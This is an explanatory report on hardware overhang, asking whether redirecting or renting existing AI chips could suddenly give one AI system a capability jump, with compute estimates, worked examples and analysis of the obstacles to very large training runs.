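# Hardware overhang: whether more computing power alone can produce a sudden jump in AI capability

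## What a hardware overhang is and how to measure one

A hardware overhang is a state in which much more computing power is available than current artificial intelligence (AI) systems use, so their use of it could rise quickly. The term comes from AI forecasting. People who worry about an overhang imagine chips accumulating in data centres, where they do other work or serve many AI systems at once. In this scenario, someone then finds better software, or a company decides to concentrate its chips, and one AI system gets ten or a thousand times more computing power than any system had a month earlier. If capability rises closely enough with computing power, that system becomes far more capable within weeks, without any new factories or chip designs.

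Modern AI needs computing power at two stages, training and inference. Most leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, one for each connection in the network. In training, chips process an enormous amount of text and other data and gradually adjust those numbers, usually over weeks or months. Inference means using the finished network to answer questions, write code or carry out a task. Much the same chips can do both jobs, so an overhang can exist at either stage.

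### Several meanings of one term

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from a group that researches AI forecasting, defines the term by inference, meaning the running of AI systems. An overhang exists if, by the time somebody develops the software for a powerful AI system, there is already enough hardware to run many such systems. Many powerful systems would then probably be running almost immediately after the first. If the software is instead developed while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare until the cost falls.

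In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman defines overhang differently, as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly by training with more computing power. It can be measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. This definition does not depend on human-level AI or on any breakthrough. Stein-Perlman needed it for a debate about whether limits on training would lead to faster progress later.

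Other writers speak of a computing overhang when new algorithms exploit existing computers far better than the old ones did. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes one such route, in which AI systems find better network designs and training methods and so improve quickly on existing chips. That may well be a way to get a sudden jump, but the hardware does not change, so it is clearer to call it a gain in software efficiency, meaning a fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability.

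The training overhang is the factor by which the largest training run could quickly grow. The inference overhang is the gap between the computing power available and what one copy of a trained model needs to run. Either can be large while the other is negligible.

### The argument of 2010 and 2014

The idea of a hardware overhang took its standard form in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), a reply to an older argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec and others. As the paper states it, the older argument is that inexpensive computers will exceed the processing power of the human brain within several decades, that programmers will probably write human-level AI within two decades after that, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Sandberg's summary of the conference talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives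 looser dates, with cheap human-level processors by about 2040, up to 30 years for the software, and an "intelligence explosion" (AI improving AI at an accelerating rate) by 2070.

Critics usually attacked the second step, since people can have a fast computer without knowing how to make it intelligent. Sandberg partly agreed. Better hardware had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but software had often brought bigger jumps, and a billionfold gain in hardware since 1970 had not made machines nearly a billion times more intelligent. Sandberg suspected a serial bottleneck, because adding people may not speed up the rare insights that AI needs, so 10,000 researchers working for one year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 working for ten.

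Shulman and Sandberg compared what would happen if hardware were holding AI back with what would happen if software were. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI appears about as soon as anyone can afford to run it, on a machine near the limit of what a project can buy. Little computing power is left for more copies, so further growth has to wait for new hardware. If software is the limit, hardware passes the necessary level and keeps improving for years while researchers look for the missing idea. When they find it, they can run many copies at once, or a faster or bigger version. If hardware per dollar doubled every two years and the idea came twenty years after the hardware was good enough, the budget that could first have run one copy would buy about a thousand times the computing power one copy needs.

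Sandberg concluded, counterintuitively, that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while pessimists should expect a late and abrupt one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition.

Four years later Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, gave a short version for general readers. If the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult" while computing power keeps doubling, the eventual AIs could copy themselves across the existing hardware, outnumber humans quickly, and perhaps run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built the same thought into a larger argument in the book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, reproduces its central equation:

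rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom's case for a fast transition depends on optimization power rising or recalcitrance falling around the time AI reaches human level. Optimization power rises as a promising system attracts money and people, and later as the system does some of the work itself. Hardware can lower recalcitrance because, once the software works, its owner can buy or rent more computers, which may multiply the system's resources by orders of magnitude without any new idea. More computers can run more copies, and faster ones let the system think faster, but Bostrom granted that whether they also improve the quality of its thought is less straightforward. He concluded that a transition within minutes to days,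 or within months to years, was more likely than one over decades. The book also allows that there may be little hardware left to add. A program that first runs on a desktop computer can be scaled up a thousandfold for little money, but one that already fills a supercomputer cannot.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that any AI showing promise would already be running near the peak of the hardware its makers could plausibly get, because otherwise they would be leaving "money on the table". A commenter on the reading-group guide found it odd that a project would not yet have bought much hardware if it is cheap, helpful and a partial substitute for good software. Somebody replied that extra computers might be useless until the right algorithm arrives and then suddenly become useful, but conceded that this would still leave the software's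 abrupt improvement unexplained.

The objection is a good one against a large training overhang in a rich and competitive industry, but it is much weaker against an inference overhang. In 2010, Shulman and Sandberg treated the hardware needed to have an AI as the hardware needed to run it, but neural networks take far more hardware to train than to run. A reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's essay guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4 trained on about 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and could run on about eight. If that is roughly right, the machine that trained the model could run about 1,250 copies of it on the day training ended, even though hardware was scarce throughout. So there is an overhang even in the hardware-limited branch of the argument, where little hardware was supposed to be left over for copies. Companies draw on this surplus every time they release a model to the public.

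### Units

A neural network's arithmetic is mostly multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic, such as a data-centre GPU or one of Google's TPUs. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, has a peak speed of about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

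Since many kinds of accelerator are in use, analysts convert them all to H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, compares chips by their peak 8-bit operations rather than 16-bit. An H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a chip that runs no faster at 8 bits counts for half as many H100e as it would in a 16-bit comparison.

Real workloads never reach peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory or from one another. The fraction of peak speed that a workload reaches is called utilisation, and Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% in large training runs.

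There are two standard ways to estimate the compute behind a trained model, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set side by side. One can count operations:

training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

Each connection costs one multiplication and one addition when an example goes forward through the network, hence the 2. Working out the adjustments afterwards costs about twice as much again, hence the 3. Or one can count hardware:

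training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

By convention, the total covers only the final version of the system, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* specifies. It excludes failed attempts and preliminary experiments, although these also use chips.

FLOP/s is a poorer guide for inference, because inference speed depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

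### From chips to a capability jump

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency relative to some reference year. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's needed for the same result, each FLOP now counts as three of last year's. For a single AI system the quantity breaks down like this:

effective compute = chips available × share given to one system × speed per chip × utilisation × software efficiency

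The product is a rate, and multiplying it by the length of a training run gives the run's total computation. Some factors can change much faster than others. A manager can change the share in a day, at least on paper, whereas raising the speed per chip requires a new design, and adding chips requires factories, buildings and electricity. "Available" is hard to define because AI developers use many chips that they do not own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates use from ownership for that reason. Utilisation is hard to classify because engineers raise it partly by writing better code. Counting it as hardware does little harm, though, because it cannot exceed 100%, so a run at 40% could gain at most a factor of 2.5.

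"Hardware alone" means that the last factor, software efficiency, stays fixed. This condition is stricter than it may sound. Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if somebody had done a training run of the same size in 2018. Any difference would be due to software and know-how, and gains of that sort don't count toward a jump from hardware alone.

There is no agreed threshold for how large and fast a gain must be to count as a jump. This report uses its own convention, which defines a capability jump as a gain worth at least a year of the recent trend that arrives within about three months. According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, effective compute for AI training has recently risen about tenfold a year, so a jump corresponds to roughly a tenfold increase or more. Better software normally provides part of that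 increase. With software fixed, the hardware factors must provide all of it within about three months.

### A worked example

A hypothetical data centre has 100,000 H100s. Its owner normally uses 10,000 of them for the largest training run and the rest for customers and experiments. A run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. Its training compute is 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is enough, by the other formula, to train a network of 500 billion connections in one pass over 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

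If the owner gives the run all 100,000 chips, the total becomes 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The training overhang is a factor of 10.

The finished 500-billion-connection model needs much less computing power to run than to train. At one byte per connection, it takes up 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so eight chips can hold one copy with some memory left for the computation. The inference overhang is the 12,500 copies that the data centre could run.

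Both overhangs depend on the same chips, and using the first shrinks the second. Developers who train with more compute usually enlarge the network and the data together, so with ten times the compute they train a network about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times more text. Each copy of the larger network then needs more chips, so the same chips can run fewer copies.

| | Ordinary run | Run on the whole data centre |
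|---|---|---|
| Chips used in training | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Connections in the network | 500 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Chips needed to run one copy | 8 | about 25 |
| Copies the data centre can run | 12,500 | about 4,000 |

Measured from the day the training run starts, the tenfold run only just meets the threshold for a capability jump, and only under generous assumptions. These are that customers and researchers go without chips for 90 days, that 32 trillion tokens of useful text exist, and that ten times the physical compute improves capability as much as a normal year of progress does. Utilisation must also stay at 40% across ten times as many chips. At 30%, the gain in compute is 7.5-fold and the run misses the threshold.

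The inference overhang can be used within minutes or hours, the time it takes to load copies of a trained network onto idle chips. But each of the 12,500 copies is only as capable as the first, and how much more they can do together depends on how well the work divides among them.

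## How much AI computing power exists and who uses it

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold accelerators with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, or 200 times that of the imaginary data centre in the worked example. At full power, the chips would draw over 10 gigawatts (GW), not counting the servers and buildings around them. That is around twice New York City's average consumption, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

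Not all 20 million were running, because new chips have to be built into servers and installed in buildings with power and cooling. If this takes three months, only the chips sold by the end of September were running at the end of 2025, about 16 million H100e. If it takes six months, the figure is about 12 million. There is little evidence on how long the delay is. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. But Nvidia may book a sale when a chip reaches a server builder, well before a cloud company receives it, so the full delay between sale and use may be longer.

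### How Epoch AI counts chips

Chipmakers rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter and comments on which products sold. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models and divides each part by the model's estimated price. The prices come from press reports and analysts, and any error in them makes the count wrong too. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes a price of $22,000 to $30,000 for the H100 and the closely related H200.

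Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. These figures are a good check on Epoch AI's model, which gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model is slightly high for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell, which is close for a method that relies on reported prices.

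Other makers' chips are harder to count. Google has mostly kept its TPUs for its own data centres, so Epoch AI estimates their number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and a model of what each chip costs to produce. Its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least reliable. It cut its Trainium2 count from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a number. It also raised its estimate of total TPU computing power by 36% after revising its assumptions about which versions had shipped. For most individual chip types, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The world total is probably more certain, since Nvidia, the best-documented maker, accounts for over 13 million of the 20 million. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but this has little effect because most of the stock was sold in the last two years.

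The computing power available to the companies that use the chips can also be estimated from their electricity capacity. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment needs about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A Blackwell chip needs about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt supports about 1,200 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales and estimates its total at 1.74 million H100e. Epoch's estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 is 1.64 million.

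### Growth, and the stock in 2026

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. It roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew faster, about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025.

Sales of new AI computing power are growing more slowly than the total stock. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If that rate continues, the stock's growth will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

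These rates allow a rough projection for 2026. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments of about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, or about 26% a quarter, they would be about 5.7, 7.1, 9.0 and 11.3 million in the four quarters of 2026. Cumulative sales would reach about 33 million by the middle of the year, 42 million by the end of September and 53 million by the end of December. If chips start running three months after they are sold, about 42 million H100e would be running at the end of the year.

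The trade press article *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the largest sites represent about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the compute deployed worldwide in July 2026. That implies a worldwide total of about 44 million H100e, a third more than the projected sales to that date. But the list includes some sites still under construction, so this calculation may not be valid, and the projection is the safer guide.

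### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

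A laboratory inside a large company may get only part of the computing power its parent owns. At the end of 2025, Google owned AI chips equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100s, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. About half of Google's AI computing power served its cloud business, and search, advertising and other products used part of the rest. Epoch AI's central guess is that Google DeepMind used 46% of the running capacity, but the share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Meta also needs many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users.

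Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The last two columns compare its median estimates with the 16 million H100e running at the time.

| Developer | H100e used (median) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | 16 million divided by own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
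| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | 9.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | 10.1 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | 13.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | 16.1 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | 26.0 |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the computing power that was running. If only 12 million H100e were running, they used about half. The rest went to smaller developers, to companies running freely downloadable models, and to systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations.

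The figures for 2026 will look different, partly because developers now rent computing power from one another. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100e that had served SpaceXAI. It is also not clear whether OpenAI's figure should include the machines Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, since OpenAI did not control them and could not switch them to research. Epoch AI leaves them out, and including them might raise OpenAI's figure by up to a quarter.

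### The ceiling on a sudden increase

If every other owner had handed its running accelerators to OpenAI at the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing power would have grown 9.2-fold, from 1.74 million H100e to 16 million. Given the uncertainty in both numbers, the increase could have been as small as 5.5-fold or as large as 13-fold. Even in this extreme case, the central estimate is just short of the tenfold increase that corresponds to a capability jump.

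This comparison is between whole fleets, but a single AI system never has a whole fleet to itself. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and research in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the largest run used a tenth of the company's fleet, it could in principle grow 92-fold, and the first tenfold increase would come from the company's own chips.

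Any real transfer would be smaller. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If running chips are distributed the same way, OpenAI could have increased its compute at most 6.6-fold using only chips in the United States. It would gain about as much, 6.7-fold, if it took every chip in the world except those of the other four developers in the table. These chips are already in use, and any moved to one system would have to be taken from work that earns revenue. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for model-generated text is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and rental prices for GPUs rose about 30% in early 2026.

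OpenAI's ceiling has probably fallen since. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Newer chips give more computing power per dollar, so its fleet should at least triple and may quadruple, to between 5.2 and 7 million H100e. Dividing the projected 42 million H100e running at the end of 2026 by that fleet gives a ceiling between six and eight. *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025 and 5 GW in 2026. At roughly 1,000 H100e per megawatt, 5 GW is about 5 million H100e, so Anthropic's ceiling would drop from 13 to about 8. Its spending is consistent with a steep rise in capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports a compute bill of $5.6 billion for the second quarter, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing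 by 4x per year* (You) puts compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third.

The ceiling falls as the developer's share of running compute rises, because it equals one divided by that share. If a developer's fleet grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, the ceiling shrinks by a quarter each year, from 9.2 to 6.9, then 5.2, then 3.9. Epoch AI works through a similar case for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Starting from a joint share of 20%, they would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. They could then grow only 1.25-fold by taking over existing chips, and any further growth would have to wait for new chips to be made. Epoch AI calls the illustration naive, and it depends on both companies' revenue continuing to grow rapidly. If revenue fell short, they would rent less compute and the ceiling would rise again.

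The room for a larger training run is shrinking in relative terms, but the number of chips that could be taken over to run more copies of a model is growing. At the end of 2025, about 14 million H100e were running outside OpenAI's fleet, and a year later the number is likely to be at least 35 million. At eight H100s per copy, as in the worked example, those chips could run about 1.8 million extra copies in the first case and 4.4 million in the second.

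### Hardware outside AI data centres

Epoch AI's count leaves out ordinary processors, phones and gaming GPUs, although some people use gaming GPUs for AI. The table below gives a rough idea of how much computing power these devices have. The device counts and speeds are round assumptions, and each could be wrong by a factor of three.

| Hardware | Assumed number | Assumed 8-bit operations per second, each | H100e on paper | Typical memory |
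|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPUs | 200 million | 100 trillion | 10 million | 8–24 GB |
| Processors in personal computers | 1.5 billion | 2 trillion | 1.5 million | 8–32 GB |
| Processors in servers | 100 million | 10 trillion | 0.5 million | hundreds of GB |
| Phones | 5 billion | 5 trillion | 13 million | 4–12 GB |
| Bitcoin miners | several million | none usable | 0 | none usable |

On paper this comes to about 25 million H100e, more than all the accelerators sold by the end of 2025, but very little of it could help to train a large model. Training the 500-billion-connection network of the worked example takes about 16 bytes of memory per connection, or 8,000 GB, because the chips must store the adjustments as well as the network. That would fill the memory of 1,000 gaming GPUs with 8 GB each. If the GPUs are in 1,000 different homes, each one has to send its intermediate results to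 the next over the internet, around 80 kilobytes per token counting both directions. A home connection that uploads 50 megabits a second can send the results for about 80 tokens a second, while the 1,000 GPUs could do the arithmetic for more than 16,000, so they would be idle over 99% of the time. Inside a data centre, an H100's direct links to its neighbours are more than 100,000 times faster than the home connection. Better ways of splitting the work over slow links would help, but they would be an improvement in software.

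Running the finished model is less demanding, but still awkward. A 500 GB copy would need 63 such GPUs, and with a 30-millisecond delay between homes, each token would take about two seconds. Phones have the same trouble with memory and connections, and they also overheat and drain their batteries. Gaming GPUs and recent phones can run small models well. A network of 8 billion connections, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 4 GB, which fits on either.

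Servers with ordinary processors are the most useful of the remaining hardware, since a single well-equipped one can hold the entire 500 GB network. But its memory delivers perhaps 500 GB a second, and the processor has to read the whole network for each token. The server therefore generates about one token a second for a single user, while eight H100s could generate about fifty.

Bitcoin mining machines add no AI computing power, because their circuits compute only one cryptographic function and cannot do a neural network's arithmetic. Until 2022, people mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum mostly with gaming GPUs, which the first row of the table already includes. Mining companies also have buildings with large power connections that can house AI accelerators.

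## How fast existing chips can be redirected to one AI system

The quickest way to give one AI system more computing power is to take chips from the same company's other work. An operator stops one program and starts another, which takes minutes to hours if the new program is ready. The Chinese developer DeepSeek does this every day. According to its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025), it serves customers from up to 278 eight-chip servers at busy hours and moves some of them to research and training at night. On average, about 227 servers served customers, which left around 18% of the 278 for other work.

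How much a company could gain depends on how it already divides its chips, and developers publish little about that. OpenAI split its compute evenly between customers and research in 2025, while Epoch AI finds that most of Anthropic's compute spending that year went to research and training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes regular public reporting on the subject and includes a snapshot for 13 to 20 July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that about 6% of research and development compute in the snapshot went to safety work and about 12% to research driven by AI systems. Neither figure measures how much compute the largest training run used, which is needed to calculate a training overhang.

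*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a fuller breakdown, but only as an example of what a company might disclose. Its hypothetical developer uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 19% for customers, 4% for checking for misuse and 4% for other research, and leaves 7% idle. With a split like that, cutting off every customer would free about a fifth of the chips and end the company's revenue. Stopping the capability research would free about three times as many, so a company in a hurry would presumably take chips from there first.

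A developer may be unable to redirect some of the chips that run its models, even when it pays for them. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 ran its Claude models inside products sold by cloud companies.

### A run thirty times larger

The training runs behind most of Anthropic's recent models are small compared with the company's fleet of chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well.

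A million H100e at 40% utilisation for 90 days would supply far more:

1,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP

A million H100-equivalents running for 90 days would do about 31 times 10^26 FLOP, so they would reach 10^26 in less than three days. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and may have around 5 million at the end of 2026, when a million would be about a fifth of its capacity. A 10^26 run spread over 90 days needs only about 32,000. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, gives a similar figure for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, having first guessed 50,000 H100s' worth of compute and then halved the guess to 25,000 after a disclosure.

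The table compares the two runs, using the same ratio of text to connections as the earlier worked example, 16 bytes of memory per connection during training, and a rent of $2 per H100e per hour.

| | 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100s needed for 90 days | 32,000 | 1 million |
| Connections in the network | 0.9 trillion | 5.1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 18 trillion | 100 trillion |
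| H100s needed to hold one copy during training | 180 | 1,000 |
| H100s needed to run one finished copy | 15 | 80 |
| Rent | $140 million | $4.3 billion |

The thirtyfold gap probably does not apply to the largest models. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's releases, and Nesov points out that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov supposes, the million-chip run would be ten times larger. Another LessWrong page, *my picture of the present in ai*, gives a higher estimate of about 10^27 for Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The supporting calculation assumes 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% utilisation, which gives 1.3 × 10^27. That figure counts 8-bit operations, of which the million H100e would supply 6.2 × 10^27, twice their 16-bit total, so the gap from the 10^27 estimate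 would be about sixfold. Nesov also expects a still bigger model from a pretraining run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027, and guesses that it will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP at 16 bits, about half as much as the million-chip run.

Redirecting existing chips could therefore suddenly give one AI system up to about thirty times the computing power used for an ordinary 2026 model, or six to ten times that used for the best ones. Only the top of the six-to-tenfold range reaches the tenfold increase that corresponds to a capability jump. How much more capable even a thirtyfold increase would make a system is a separate question.

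### Why developers don't run it

Developers would have to take most of the chips from experiments, which are how they learn to use compute more efficiently. Nesov estimates that the pretraining improvements that became available in 2026 give about a threefold gain in effective compute. Unlike the compute used in a giant run, such a gain carries over to later runs. A developer that expects another such improvement within the year has a good reason to wait for it before committing a million chips to one run.

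Taking the chips from customers would be expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. The finished model would also be harder to sell. Each copy would occupy more than five times as many chips as a copy of the smaller model, so the company would have to serve fewer people with the same chips or charge much more.

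The run in the table would also need enough text to train on. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the world's usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The run would need about a third of the central estimate, or the whole stock if the lowest estimate is right. Developers can repeat text, add images and video, or have models write new material, but they have to prepare and test the data before the run begins.

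The run could also fail. Settings that work in a small run may make a large one unstable, and an error that goes unnoticed for a month wastes a month of computing on a million chips. Developers reduce this risk by training a series of smaller models and extrapolating from the results. Kaplan says pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If the loss in a big run rises above the forecast, the engineers know something has gone wrong. But a forecast across a factor of 31 leaves much more room for error than one across a factor of three, and this is probably the main technical reason companies increase the size of their runs in steps.

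If a war broke out or a rival suddenly pulled ahead, a board or a government might decide to give up a quarter's revenue and experiments to redirect the chips to one system. A company that cut off its customers couldn't cover its compute bill for long, so someone else would have to pay. The shortage of training text and the risk of failure would remain, and failure would be more likely if the engineers rushed and skipped the intermediate model sizes.

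### Making a million chips work as one

A company that went ahead would have to split the job among the chips, and splitting it causes most of the engineering problems.

The network, with its 5.1 trillion connections, takes up about 80,000 GB of memory during training, so engineers must first split each copy across about 1,000 H100s. Newer accelerators have two or three times as much memory, so each copy needs fewer of them.

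Chips that share one copy of the network have to exchange intermediate results constantly, because each layer of the network works on the output of the layer before. Each of the eight H100s in a standard server can exchange data with the others at up to 900 GB a second, but typically gets only about 50 GB a second to chips in other servers. Engineers therefore put the parts of the network that exchange the most data in the same server. Chips that a company bought for serving customers may lack even the slower links between servers, because a copy of a 500-billion-connection model fits in a single server. Adding cables and switches to such a cluster would probably take weeks or months.

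The million chips form a thousand groups of a thousand. Each group trains its own copy of the model on different text, and after every step all the groups average their adjustments so that the copies stay identical. If one step covers 100 million tokens, the arithmetic takes about 7.7 seconds. Each chip holds about 10 GB of adjustments and must send roughly twice that amount to average them, which takes 0.4 seconds at 50 GB a second. The chips would spend about 5% of their time waiting, or less if they begin sending before the arithmetic finishes.

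This gets harder as the number of chips grows. If the step stays at 100 million tokens, adding chips leaves less text for each one, and the averaging takes up a larger share of the time. If the step grows instead, the extra text eventually adds little, because the adjustments computed from 200 million tokens point in nearly the same direction as those from 100 million. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a small loss of this kind, with utilisation falling from 43% on about 8,000 H100s to 41% on 16,000.

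Failures are a bigger worry. Meta's run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly from faulty hardware. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on a million chips would be interrupted about every three minutes. Meta restarted from a saved copy each time and still kept the chips doing useful work for over 90% of the run. That method can't work at the larger scale, because the next failure would often come before the restart finished. The job would have to continue on the other 999 groups while engineers swapped a spare server into the broken one. Companies already keep spares, which are part of the 7% of idle compute in Larsen and Dean's illustration.

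These problems all look solvable, and large developers have software for each of them, but they have tested it only at the sizes they already run. Reassigning a million chips may take a day, and getting them to work together at 40% utilisation could well take weeks more.

### Renting more chips

A company can also rent chips someone else has already installed. The largest recent case is Anthropic's takeover of Colossus 1. The deal also covers part of SpaceX's neighbouring site, Colossus 2, and costs up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. The chips were already running, so Anthropic did not have to wait for them to be installed.

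Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100e, equal to roughly a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. That adds modestly to the company's total computing power, but it is a large gain if used for a single system. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, the site supplies 8.7 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly nine times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train.

Anthropic seems to have paid extra to get computing power quickly. If the $15 billion paid for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be about $6 per H100e per hour, compared with the roughly $1.95 that Epoch AI assumes Anthropic paid in 2024. The true price is lower because the deal includes some of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI still suspects a large premium. Anthropic's accounts also suggest that speed was expensive. The company went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to a $567 million loss in the third, which Rijo (2026),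 in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to $5 billion of short-term compute.

Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of how quickly renting can add capacity. It spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and, by You's estimate, nearly $10 billion in the third. Spending therefore nearly doubled each quarter in 2026, partly because prices rose. This means that a company in an unusually strong position to rent at most about doubled its computing power in three months.

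Anthropic's long-term contracts could not have helped it add computing power much faster. Rijo puts its compute commitments at $895.4 billion, or 22 years of spending at the third-quarter rate, so most of that must be for later capacity. A company that needs chips this month has to find an owner with a less profitable use for them. SpaceX was such an owner, partly because it was expanding Colossus 2 towards 1.4 million H100e at the time. If several developers looked for chips this way at once, they would mostly drive up the price.

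### Pooling several companies' chips

At the end of 2025, the five leading developers had 6.1 million H100e between them, 3.5 times OpenAI's fleet and about five times Anthropic's. To put all these chips into one project, they would have to show each other their training methods, agree on who controls the result and break promises to customers. There is no public case of leading rivals pooling their chips to train a model together. A government might compel them, but the negotiations alone could use up the three months in which a capability jump has to happen.

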